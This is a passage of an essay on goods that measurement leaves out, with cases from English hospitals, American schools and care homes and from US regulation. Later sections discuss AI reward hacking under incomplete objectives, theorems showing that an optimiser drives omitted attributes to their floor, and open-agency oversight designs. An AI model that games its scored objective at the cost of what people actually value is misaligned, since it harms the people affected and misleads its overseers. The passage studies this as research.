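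That is good evidence about bankruptcy, but a bank might also care that one of the firms employs half a town. The study can't show whether that should matter, because the researchers scored only bankruptcies. An officer who favored the firm for the town's sake would have been marked wrong if it failed.

Dawes limited his claim to predicting one number from others, though he also suggested using the same kind of sum where nobody can measure the outcome, such as an applicant's eventual "professional self-actualization". That may be sensible, but nobody can test it. When critics asked whether judges might be better at predicting more important, long-range outcomes, he replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that in 25 years nobody had produced an example of judges doing better. This is a strong reply about forecasts, but it doesn't help decide which outcomes are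 worth forecasting.

If the councillor in the library debate says that closing the library will make older residents ill, she is making a forecast, and she should probably trust a good formula over her own impression. But she may instead say that their company matters even if nobody's health suffers. That is a claim about what the council should care about, and the loan officers' poor record is no evidence against it.

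### When leaving something out does no harm

Leaving out an unmeasured good is harmless if it hardly varies between the options. A council choosing between two firms to run the same library van on the same route can ignore the companionship that residents found at the library, because they lose it either way, but it can't ignore that companionship when deciding whether to close the library. A memo written for one decision may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

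It is also harmless to leave out a good that rises and falls with something measured. In Denver, danger to bystanders tracked the risk of serious injury almost exactly, so the researchers could have dropped either from the ratings, provided they doubled the weight of the other. If dignity is just another name for respect for autonomy, as some critics think, a reviewer who has properly accounted for autonomy loses nothing by leaving out dignity. But two goods that rose and fell together in the past may stop doing so when a new kind of option appears. A council that had compared only libraries might find that visits and conversation rose together, then discover that a library van making short stops gets plenty of visits but hardly any conversation.

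Finally, leaving out a benefit does no harm if no plausible value for it would change the decision. If closing the library saved £2 million a year and a dozen people met there, the councillor wouldn't need to put a price on their company, especially since the council could rent them a room. If closing it saved £40,000, she couldn't be so sure. She could then use break-even analysis to work out how large the omitted benefit would have to be to change the decision, so she would at least know what she was assuming.

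Someone has to examine the unmeasured good, at least roughly, to know that any of these conditions holds. The last condition also applies only if the good has a size. Some goods work as side constraints, limits that a plan may not cross whatever it would gain. For example, a university that has resolved never to reject applicants because of their religion doesn't consider how much doing so would improve its students' grades.

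## What became of unmeasured goods in hospitals, schools, care homes and regulation?

Public services have neglected unmeasured goods both because nobody had measured the damage and because the people in charge cared more about something else. A new measure helps when managers would have acted had they known about the damage, but much less when they were knowingly sacrificing the good. In the best-documented cases, low priority usually explains more of the neglect than the lack of a measure does, although the two causes are often hard to separate.

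### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000, patients in England could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation after a specialist put them on the waiting list. The government told hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) to cut the maximum wait in stages, to 15 months by March 2002, 12 by March 2003, 9 by March 2004 and 6 by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss those who failed. Academics called the regime "targets and terror".

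Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had gained control of their own health services in 1999, did not copy it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by the end of March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

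England might have improved faster for reasons other than its targets, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004 in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* They estimated that the targets regime cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent and those waiting more than a year by nearly 60 per cent.

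In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), the same team looked for side effects of the targets. This time they estimated that the targets had shortened the average wait by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, exceeded by only one patient in ten, by 55 days. Part of that difference arose because waits in Scotland grew longer, so the estimate assumes that English waits would also have grown without the targets. The poor record of Wales and Northern Ireland makes this assumption more plausible.

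If hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other work, some of the damage should have appeared in their records. Propper and colleagues found no fall in emergency admissions and no change in how long patients stayed. Relative to Scotland, planned admissions rose by 11 per cent and deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, from an average of about 1.7 per cent. Deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack also fell.

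Some managers manipulated the lists. For each extra percentage point of a hospital's waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit, the hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but it also took 14 more off the list and suspended the waits of 8 more. Some of these patients had good reasons for leaving the list, such as having been treated elsewhere. Others may never have had their operation, and the death rates covered only patients whom a hospital had treated. The researchers called their measures of quality "quite crude".

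Later evidence is mixed. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary of a study of 161 English hospital trusts, reports that shorter waits were associated with more patients returning to hospital within 28 days, perhaps because doctors had sent them home too early. But patients also reported larger improvements in their health when waits were shorter. These are correlations, and a well-run hospital might do better on both waits and recovery without either causing the other.

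In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Staff recorded that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Follow-up appointments are as easy to count as first ones, so the government could have included them in the target too.

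Nobody systematically audited the figures either. In 2004/05, hospitals reported seeing 96 per cent of accident and emergency (A&E) patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they were seen that quickly. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap. Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports meeting its target, a minister can't tell whether all is well, staff have neglected something unmeasured, they have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or they have falsified the figures.

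### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, lay in soiled sheets and called for help that didn't come. Some relatives took the sheets home to wash. The government asked the barrister Robert Francis to investigate. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) describes staff leaving patients on commodes for far too long, and putting meals out of reach and later taking them away untouched.

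Francis heard spoken evidence about the care of 33 patients, and in 22 of those cases there were serious concerns about help with using the toilet. About half of the patients and families who gave spoken evidence described problems with food or drink. He chose these cases partly because they illustrated common themes, so they don't show what share of all patients suffered these problems. A substantial minority of the 966 members of the public who contacted the inquiry had only good things to say. But so many people gave similar accounts, many of them before the scandal became public, that Francis had little doubt about what had happened.

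The hospital's managers watched the A&E waiting time and the budget. Some staff feared they could lose their jobs for missing a target, and Francis found persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate A&E records. But the neglect on the wards was due more to money than to the waiting-time target. At the end of the 2006/07 financial year, the trust that ran the hospital had to find £10 million of savings, and it cut staff without properly knowing how many it needed. A later review showed that it had been short of nurses even before the cuts. The new director of nursing saw that the review was needed in December 2006, but the trust didn't complete it until March 2008.

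Counting nurses would have been easy and might have prevented some of the harm. It is harder to argue that patients' dignity suffered because it was not quantified. Nurses and doctors had complained about standards of care, and relatives had written letters. The NHS already had benchmarks for privacy, dignity and help with using the toilet, which Francis reprints. The trust kept answering complaints with action plans that would have prevented the next incidents if anyone had carried them out.

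The directors, though, knew less than the staff. They received reports on the themes of complaints, but Francis found no evidence that anyone told them the details. A director who read "nursing care" in a report would not have learned that someone's mother had spent the night in a wet bed. The directors were shocked when members of Cure the NHS, a group of patients and families, finally spoke to them. A count of soiled beds might have alerted them sooner, but reading the complaint letters would have done so too.

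Numbers also helped to expose the scandal. The trust had too readily accepted a procedural explanation for its death rate figures, but concern about them led the national regulator to investigate. Francis concluded, reasonably given what he had heard, that "people must always come before numbers". But without the death rate, outsiders might have taken even longer to listen to the families.

Francis then chaired a second inquiry, into the regulators and other outside bodies. In 2013 he criticised standards and checks that paid too little attention to how a service affected its patients. The next year the government legally required hospitals and care homes in England to treat people with dignity and respect. On paper, the requirement is a side constraint, because a hospital can't excuse a breach by pointing to short waiting times.

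### Hours of history and science

American schools cut back on subjects that teachers had been testing for generations. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to test children in reading and mathematics every year from about age eight to fourteen and set penalties for schools that fell short. States also had to begin testing science by 2007/08, but less often, and did not have to count the results towards the penalties. The law required no tests in history, art or music.

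In the winter of 2006/07 the Center on Education Policy, an independent research group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of school districts, of which 349 replied. Since 2002, 62 per cent had increased the time their elementary schools spent on reading or mathematics, and 44 per cent had also cut time from something else. The table, from the Center's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008), shows how much time those districts cut.

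| Subject or period | Share of all districts that cut it | Minutes a week before, where cut | Minutes a week after, where cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social studies, including history | 36% | 239 | 164 |
| Science | 28% | 226 | 152 |
| Recess | 20% | 184 | 144 |
| Art and music | 16% | 154 | 100 |
| Physical education | 9% | 115 | 75 |

Districts that added reading time increased it from 378 minutes a week to 520, and those that added mathematics time increased it from 264 to 352. For each of the other subjects, most districts kept the time unchanged, but those that cut it typically did so by about a third.

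These figures depend on officials' reports of how schools had spent their time five years earlier, and the survey had no comparison group of districts without the law. The US Education Department disputed the findings, telling Education Week (2007) that a quarter of elementary schools had lengthened teaching time for all pupils between 2003/04 and 2004/05, while 2 per cent or fewer had cut art, music or physical education by half an hour or more. Those numbers cover only one year and leave out history and science. The department also said that young children were getting two more hours of teaching a week than 15 years earlier, but most of those years came before the law.

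History had no score because Congress cared more about reading and mathematics and had not asked for one. Those priorities are easy to defend. The education scholar Sandra Stotsky asked in Education Week (2007), "If you can't read, what can you do?" and added that children who can't do mathematics ultimately can't do science. A school that gives up an hour of history to help children who can barely read may have weighed the loss and accepted it.

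The cuts to science are harder to explain in that way. Hardly anyone in American politics was arguing that children needed less science, yet more than a quarter of districts cut it. The Center on Education Policy believed that schools taught whatever the state tested. The American Prospect's *Cutbacks in History, Science, Art, and Music* (2007) reports that the center proposed testing reading and mathematics in some years and other subjects in others.

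Testing more subjects might help history, but it would do little for recess. A fifth of districts had cut recess, and nobody would want to test it. A state that values recess can require a minimum number of minutes. When Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, it told states to add at least one broader indicator of school quality or pupils' success. Most chose chronic absence, which schools could calculate from the registers they already kept.

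### Falls and bedtimes in care homes

When a care home puts a woman to bed at seven because the evening shift is short of staff, its records don't show it. If she falls on the way to the bathroom, staff have to fill in a form, and her family may call a lawyer. An infection appears in a laboratory result or a prescription. Inspectors can look up falls and infections in the files, but they have to ask to find out who chose the bedtime.

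Inspectors of American nursing homes once asked residents very little. In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, criticised inspections for checking whether a home could give good care instead of whether residents were getting it. The next year Congress passed a reform that gave residents a list of rights, made interviews with them part of inspections and led to a standard assessment of every resident.

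The reform's most obvious effect was to reduce the use of physical restraints. In the late 1980s staff were tying roughly two in five residents to beds or chairs, often to stop them falling. The new law restricted this and required homes to record it. By the late 2000s the share had fallen to about one in twenty.

Restraints limited residents' freedom, and it was doubtful that they made residents safer. Tinetti and colleagues (1992) followed nearly 400 residents of Connecticut nursing homes for a year and found that serious injuries from falls were more common among those who were restrained. Staff may have restrained the frailest people, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the result gave homes little reason to expect many more broken hips if they stopped using restraints.

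Residents' everyday choices gained less. Since 2010 the standard assessment has asked residents how important it is to them to choose their own bedtime, and they can answer that it is important but they have no choice. This gave the government a rough measure of residents' control over their day, but it did not use that measure in the star ratings that families consult when choosing a home. Those ratings combine inspection results, staffing and mostly clinical measures such as serious falls. In 2016 the government rewrote its rules to say explicitly that residents may choose when they sleep and wake, but a home could still earn five stars without showing that its residents did so.

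In care homes, residents' quality of life was measured, but the results carried little weight. Officials could defend leaving them out of the ratings because many residents have dementia and can't answer reliably, and a home could coach the others. But unreliable data can't be the whole reason, since officials publish figures for falls that the homes themselves report. Regulators and families also tend to fear a fatal fall much more than years of residents being put to bed early.

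An experiment in Oregon suggests that they may sometimes fear it too much. Atul Gawande, an American surgeon, describes it in *Being Mortal* (2014). In 1983 Keren Brown Wilson opened a home in Portland for people who would otherwise have needed a nursing home. Residents could lock their own front doors and decide what to eat and when to go to bed. Oregon required Wilson to track their health, and the results came out in 1988. Residents were more satisfied with their lives, their physical and mental abilities had improved, and fewer of them had major depression.

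People chose to live in the home, so they may have differed from nursing home residents in other ways. But the state had let it open on the condition that someone measured residents' safety, which officials feared would suffer. Wilson could then answer those fears with evidence, which probably did more for residents' freedom than a survey about bedtimes would have.

### Human dignity in American regulation

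On 18 January 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13563, which directed US agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of new regulations as accurately as possible. It also allowed them to consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". Federal guidance already told agencies to describe effects they couldn't quantify, but the order explicitly included dignity among those effects.

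The Justice Department used this permission in 2012, when it issued national standards to prevent rape in prisons. The standards covered areas including staff training, the investigation of complaints and care for victims, and generally barred male officers from pat-searching women in adult prisons. The department quoted the order and wrote that sexual violence offends human dignity.

The department also did an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. The standards would cost about $470 million a year if every prison and jail complied. Using estimates of what victims suffer and what people would pay to avoid it, the department valued eliminating all sexual abuse in custody at roughly $50 billion a year. The standards' benefits would therefore equal their cost if they prevented about 1 per cent of the abuse. Dignity strengthened the case, but the calculation would have led to the same decision without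 it.

Wheelchair users' privacy helped decide a 2010 rule on access to buildings. The US Justice Department was revising its standards and estimated that requiring extra space in some single-user toilets would cost more than the benefits it could price. It kept the requirement. It calculated that the benefits would match the costs if wheelchair users valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at about 5 cents a visit where the door opened outwards, or about $2.20 where it opened inwards. Congress had made access a civil right in 1990, so officials had strong reasons to look for benefits that their first calculation had missed.

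In "Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2014), Rachel Bayefsky argues against pricing dignity by asking what people would pay for it, partly because the answer depends on how much money they have. A prisoner with no money, for example, couldn't offer any to avoid a degrading search. Bayefsky instead proposes "qualitative specificity", in which agencies explain in words exactly what dignity means in the case at hand and how the rule would affect it.

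A specific description of the harm would improve on a passing mention of dignity at the end of a long analysis. A prison official who has to write that a search forces women who have survived rape to submit to a man's hands tells the reader something a dollar figure can't convey. Two officials could still read the same description and disagree about how much cost it should justify. The toilet calculation at least showed what someone would have to believe to reject the requirement.

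The 2011 order allows agencies to consider values such as dignity but does not require them to, so its effect depends on who is in charge. An agency whose leaders care little about dignity can comply without mentioning it. President Donald Trump left the order in force during his first term. In January 2025 he revoked a 2023 order by President Joe Biden that had extended the system of regulatory review, but left the 2011 order in place.

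### How loneliness became a statistic

Few health ministers would once have thought of loneliness as their concern, but it seems to be a problem that governments took up after they could count it. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection reported that about one person in six worldwide is lonely, and it linked loneliness to some 871,000 deaths a year. A month earlier, the organisation's member states had passed their first resolution on social connection.

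But psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a loneliness scale in 1978, long before the policy. Respondents say, for example, how often they feel that they lack companionship. By the early 2000s researchers were using a three-question version in large surveys of older people. Governments could therefore have measured loneliness cheaply for decades, but they mostly chose not to.

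Britain acted on loneliness before it had an official measure of it. Jo Cox, a member of parliament, was setting up a cross-party commission on loneliness when a far-right extremist murdered her in June 2016. Her colleagues continued the work, and in January 2018 the government appointed a minister for loneliness. The Office for National Statistics recommended its standard questions that December, partly because the new policy needed them.

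A 2010 analysis by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues had helped to prepare the way. They combined 148 studies and found that people with stronger social relationships were about 50 per cent more likely to survive over the period each study covered. They compared the risk of weak relationships to that of smoking. Such studies can't easily rule out that illness makes people withdraw from their friends, and the estimate of 871,000 deaths is uncertain for the same reason. Even so, a health minister could use such a figure to ask a finance minister for funding.

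Loneliness therefore gained attention largely through its effect on deaths, which governments already counted. This helps lonely people as long as loneliness remains linked to death. A widower in excellent health who has nobody to talk to adds nothing to the 871,000 deaths, however lonely he is.

The official questions have still been useful. The British figures showed that people aged 16 to 24 were more likely than older adults to say they were often lonely, though many people had thought of loneliness mainly as a problem of old age. The figures have shown little progress since. In 2016/17, 5 per cent of adults in England said they felt lonely often or always, and later surveys have mostly put the figure at 6 or 7 per cent. The pandemic makes the trend hard to interpret, and nobody knows what would have happened without the policy.

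## What happens to an unmeasured good when measured ones are optimised?

An unmeasured good usually shrinks when it competes for time or money with goods that people are measuring and trying to increase. This happened when the English hospital postponed follow-up appointments to see new eye patients sooner, and when the American schools cut science to make room for reading. In 1991 two economists showed why a worker would likewise shift effort towards measured tasks, and computer scientists later proved a similar result for machines. An unmeasured good can survive where the assumptions behind these results fail. Things may improve at first, which makes the later loss harder to foresee.

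### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the debate over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking to drill the basic skills the tests covered.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The employer benefits from both but can observe only a noisy measure of the first, x = t₁ + error. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where β is fixed pay and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. In the simplest version, the burden on the teacher depends only on total effort, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other.

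Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy some work. Suppose a teacher will happily work eight hours a day without a bonus. If α is zero, the teacher has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the eight hours however the head asks. If α is even slightly above zero, the teacher will spend all eight hours on test preparation, because discussion is just as tiring and earns no bonus. With a larger bonus, the teacher might work nine hours, but would spend the extra hour on test preparation too.

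If an employer can't do without an unmeasured task, it does best to pay no bonus for the measured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed price and nothing extra for speed. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the usual explanation for weak bonuses, that workers dislike uncertain pay.

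Most jobs are less extreme, because more work on one task drives out only some of the other. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task and B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. Let s be the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour drives out. If the measure is exact, the model's best bonus is

α = B₁ − sB₂

Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth £10 and an hour of discussion £30. If each extra hour of preparation reduces discussion by 20 minutes, the lost discussion is worth £10, so the best bonus for preparation is zero. If it reduces discussion by only 10 minutes, the best bonus is £5 an hour. If preparation makes teachers more willing to hold discussions, the bonus should be more than £10. Errors in the measure make the best bonus smaller when workers dislike risk, but they don't change whether it should be positive.

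The employer can't work out this bonus from test scores alone, because the formula includes B₂, the value of the unmeasured work. An employer who leaves B₂ out will pay £10 an hour for test preparation even when the right bonus is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the model in American fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, so they kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits. In the model, strong incentives are safe for franchisees because they own the business and lose money if they run it down. Managers don't own it, so a large bonus for this month's sales would tempt them to neglect the restaurant's future. However, chains might also have avoided bonuses because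 managers were less willing to bear the risk of a bad year.

### From workers to machines

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) pointed out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers of AI systems face much the same problem as these employers. A designer gives a system an objective, such as a reward for certain actions, and the objective leaves out some of what people want. Employment contracts have gaps too, but people fill many of them with shared customs and common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into how to build AI that could do the same.

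YouTube offers a real case of a machine pursuing an incomplete objective. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how Google treated hours watched as a sign of how happy viewers were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, an AI engineer who had worked there, said that this favoured conspiracy theories, because people who came to believe that the rest of the media was lying kept watching YouTube. That is one former employee's account, and it doesn't show how large the effect was. His explanation is plausible, though, because an hour of a conspiracy film added as much to the total as an hour of anything else.

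Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. In their version, a system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and training scores only some of them. The system's behaviour depends partly on the scores and partly on what its designers want, and λ is the share that depends on the scores. If the designers value a quality at w and score it at r, the system acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. An unscored quality has a weight of only (1 − λ)w. They prove that it never gets more effort than the designers would choose, and generally gets less.

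How much less effort the unscored quality gets depends heavily on λ. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and training scores only one, at its true value. Ideally each would get half the effort, but the unscored quality gets 20 per cent if λ is 0.5 and 1 per cent if λ is 0.9. A system that has picked up some of its designers' aims therefore won't abandon the unscored quality completely, but it can give it very little effort.

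Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as designers give AI systems more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a constant fraction of the pairs can go wrong in their own way, designers who add tests only in proportion to the number of tools will check a shrinking share of the possible failures. But this share counts every failure equally, and many of the unchecked ones may be trivial, so the share of total value that goes unchecked could grow much more slowly.

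### The theorem on omitted goods

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned informally that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later gave the first formal account of when this happens and how much harm it does.

They describe the world by a list of L attributes, all of which people care about. The world's true value, U, rises with each attribute. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared, limited pool of resources, and a state of the world is possible only if the total it uses is within the limit. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. A machine receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. It then keeps changing the world until it can't improve its score.

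Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor at the end. The machine could reduce it slightly, which would free some resources without lowering the score, and then raise the score by using those resources on an attribute in the objective. So the machine hadn't reached its best score. The argument requires only that the omitted attribute uses resources the machine can use elsewhere, not that the machine is hostile to it.

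Ending at the floor isn't always bad. People may be happy with the result if the floor is high or they care little about the omitted attribute. The second theorem gives a condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for any level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any level of value, however low, optimisation ends at or below that level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so without the condition there is no such guarantee. The condition tends to hold when extra amounts of an attribute bring smaller and smaller benefits, or take more and more resources.

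They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. In a simulation, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell whichever two attributes the objective included.

### A hundred units

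In a smaller example, a town has a hundred units of resources to divide among wealth, health and companionship. The true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. Logarithms rise more slowly as the amounts grow, so an extra unit adds the most value when it goes to the good with the smallest amount. Doubling any of the three amounts adds 0.69, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 20 to 40.

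The town starts with 20 units of wealth, 20 of health and 60 of companionship. An optimiser (any person, organisation or AI system that searches for the highest-scoring option) then tries to maximise ln(wealth) + ln(health). It moves units out of companionship and divides them equally between the other two.

| Companionship | Wealth and health, each | Measured score | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
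| 60 | 20 | 5.99 | 10.09 |
| 50 | 25 | 6.44 | 10.35 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 7.01 | 10.52 |
| 20 | 40 | 7.38 | 10.37 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.61 | 9.92 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 0.1 | 49.95 | 7.82 | 5.52 |

The measured score rises in every row, while true value rises until the shares are equal and then falls. When companionship drops to about 12.6 units, true value is back at its starting level, and any further drop leaves the town worse off than at the start. True value can fall without limit, because each further halving of companionship lowers it by about 0.69 and the optimiser can always halve companionship again.

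For the first 27 units or so, the people who approved the objective would have good reason to be pleased. If they asked residents, they would find that life had improved. But they could not tell from the measured score when the improvement had stopped. They might notice only that the score was rising more slowly, and respond by asking for more effort.

The last gains in the measured score also cause the largest losses of true value. Cutting companionship from 10 units to 1 raises the measured score by only 0.19 but lowers true value by 2.12. An optimiser that stops at a good enough score would do far less harm than one that maximises it.

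But the early improvement depends on where the town starts. It started with 60 units of companionship, more than the ideal third, so moving some elsewhere was sensible. If it had started with 40 units of wealth, 40 of health and 20 of companionship, the optimiser would have done harm from the first unit it took from companionship.

### How much the theorem proves

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, Neth argues that the second theorem is too weak in one way and too strict in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. If a law in the town guaranteed 15 units of companionship, the optimiser would stop at 42.5, 42.5 and 15, with a true value of 10.21. That is below the best possible value of 10.52 but above the town's starting value of 10.09.

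The second theorem is too strict because its condition excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and people can suffer serious losses without reaching it. If the example uses square roots instead of logarithms, true value can't fall below zero. The town's true value then starts at 16.69, rises to 17.32 at equal shares and falls to 14.14 when companionship is gone, which is the same pattern as before even though the theorem doesn't apply.

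Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that good at its minimum would be worse than today. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The square-root town meets the condition, but the town with 15 guaranteed units doesn't.

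This version is much easier to use because people don't have to put a number on companionship. They need only judge whether any gain in wealth and health could make up for losing all of it. But they do have to know that companionship is missing from the objective. The result also applies only to the long run, and doesn't show whether the harm would take a month or a century.

Adding the missing good to the objective doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything people care about, but with the wrong trade-offs. In one example, a system that runs a restaurant is trained to optimise both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the balance is wrong, it could serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

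Suppose someone in the hundred-unit town notices the omission and adds companionship to the objective with a weight of 0.02, compared with 1 each for wealth and health. The optimiser now leaves about one unit of companionship, and true value is 7.80. The town ends up worse off than at the start unless the weight is at least about 0.29. Assigning a good a small arbitrary number, the second step in Yankelovich's account, can therefore be almost as harmful as leaving it out, and the harm is harder to spot because the good now appears in the objective.

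Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. The size of the loss also depends on which combinations of goods are possible. If every efficient option is reasonably good, even badly chosen weights can't cause a large loss.

### When an omitted good survives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that cutting an omitted good always frees resources for the measured ones. That fails if a measured good depends on the omitted one. Suppose that lonely people in the town get ill more often, so that measured health is the square root of health spending multiplied by companionship. The optimiser still tries to maximise ln(wealth) + ln(measured health), which is now

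ln(wealth) + ½ ln(health spending) + ½ ln(companionship)

The best score comes from 50 units of wealth, 25 of health spending and 25 of companionship. The optimiser keeps companionship because it contributes to health, which is part of the objective. Cutting companionship below health spending would reduce measured health by more than the extra spending could restore.

Companionship still gets less than it should. It contributes to true value twice, once through its effect on health and once for its own sake, so the best division is 33.3 units of wealth, 16.7 of health spending and 50 of companionship, which is worth 10.78. Under these assumptions, the original division of 20, 20 and 60 is worth 10.64 and the optimiser's choice is worth 10.35, so the town avoids disaster but ends up slightly worse off than before.

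Companionship is also safe only until someone finds another way to produce health. If a new drug kept lonely people as healthy as everyone else, measured health would depend on spending alone, and the optimiser would again reduce companionship towards zero. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find such a substitute, because it can search beyond the familiar options a weak one chooses among, in which many good things tend to come together, for the few that deliver the measured goods without the rest.

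*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always hurt what the proxy stands for. For instance, if every way of improving health also required the company of others, a stronger optimiser would provide more of both.

Weak optimisation can protect an omitted good even when no measured good depends on it. In the original town, people end up better off than they were if the optimiser runs out of time or ideas before companionship falls to 12.6 units. Many human organisations may have avoided worse results for this reason. A head teacher who wants higher test scores has limited hours, reluctant staff and parents who complain, and may never get near the point where more test preparation does serious harm. A machine that faced fewer of these obstacles could pursue the same objective much further.

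An omitted good may also survive if the score stops rising once the measured goods reach a certain level. Suppose the town's objective gives no credit for wealth or health above 30 units each. The optimiser can reach its maximum score and leave 40 units in companionship, for a true value of 10.49. But wasting those 40 units would give the same score, so companionship survives only if the optimiser leaves unneeded units where they are.

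The same is true of goods that compete for no resource. Addressing patients by the names they prefer takes no longer than using the wrong ones, so a hospital that optimises only waiting times gains nothing by stopping. But few goods are like this, and some seem to be only until a plan requires something they depend on. Birdsong in a hospital garden takes nothing from the wards, but if the cheapest place for a new generator is next to the garden, an optimiser that counts only cost and power will put it there, even if the noise drowns out the birds.

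## Why would reviewers of AI plans they cannot follow rely on numbers?

People who must approve an AI system's plan that they can't follow would probably rely on its forecasts and scores, because they can compare these numbers and check earlier ones against what happened. Suppose an AI planner wants to close forty bus stops. A reviewer who can't work out why can still see that it forecasts shorter journeys and that its last ten forecasts of journey times were nearly right, which is a good reason to trust this one. But a planner can build such a record only on outcomes that somebody measures, so the reviewer can't use it to judge whether people will miss the neighbours they used to meet at the stop.

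### The open agency architecture

Some researchers want to put people in roughly this position because they think it is safer than letting a single AI system plan and act alone. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls his version an open agency. People would give a goal to several planning systems, which would propose a variety of plans. Other systems would criticise the plans and help select one, and others would carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a deadline, while people and machines monitored the results. Drexler has in mind projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many specialists.

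One system can act on another's plan only if the plan exists outside the system that made it, so people can look at it too. Drexler grants that they may not always understand it, and suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". Following that rule loses little when a well-explained plan is nearly as good, but it loses more if the planner's best ideas are the ones people can't follow, and a council short of money will be tempted to make exceptions.

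David "davidad" Dalrymple worked out a more mathematical version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI systems would help people build a formal model of the part of the world that matters to the plan. Others, which he calls elicitors, would help them state in the model's terms what they want and what they want to avoid. A planner would then search for policies that do well by those preferences, and another system would work out a compromise between the stakeholders. The stakeholders would then receive "decision-relevant reports" on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and vote on whether to go ahead.

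Dalrymple now calls that draft largely outdated. He developed the idea in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the plan for a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Under this plan, an AI "gatekeeper" would check other AI systems against a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. Groups of stakeholders would use the calculated guarantees to make "go/no-go decisions".

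The programme has since changed course. Its current director, Nora Ammann, explained in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proving that software and machinery behave correctly, starting with cybersecurity. The full architecture remains a proposal, but it shows unusually clearly what people would see when they voted.

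### What the reviewers would see

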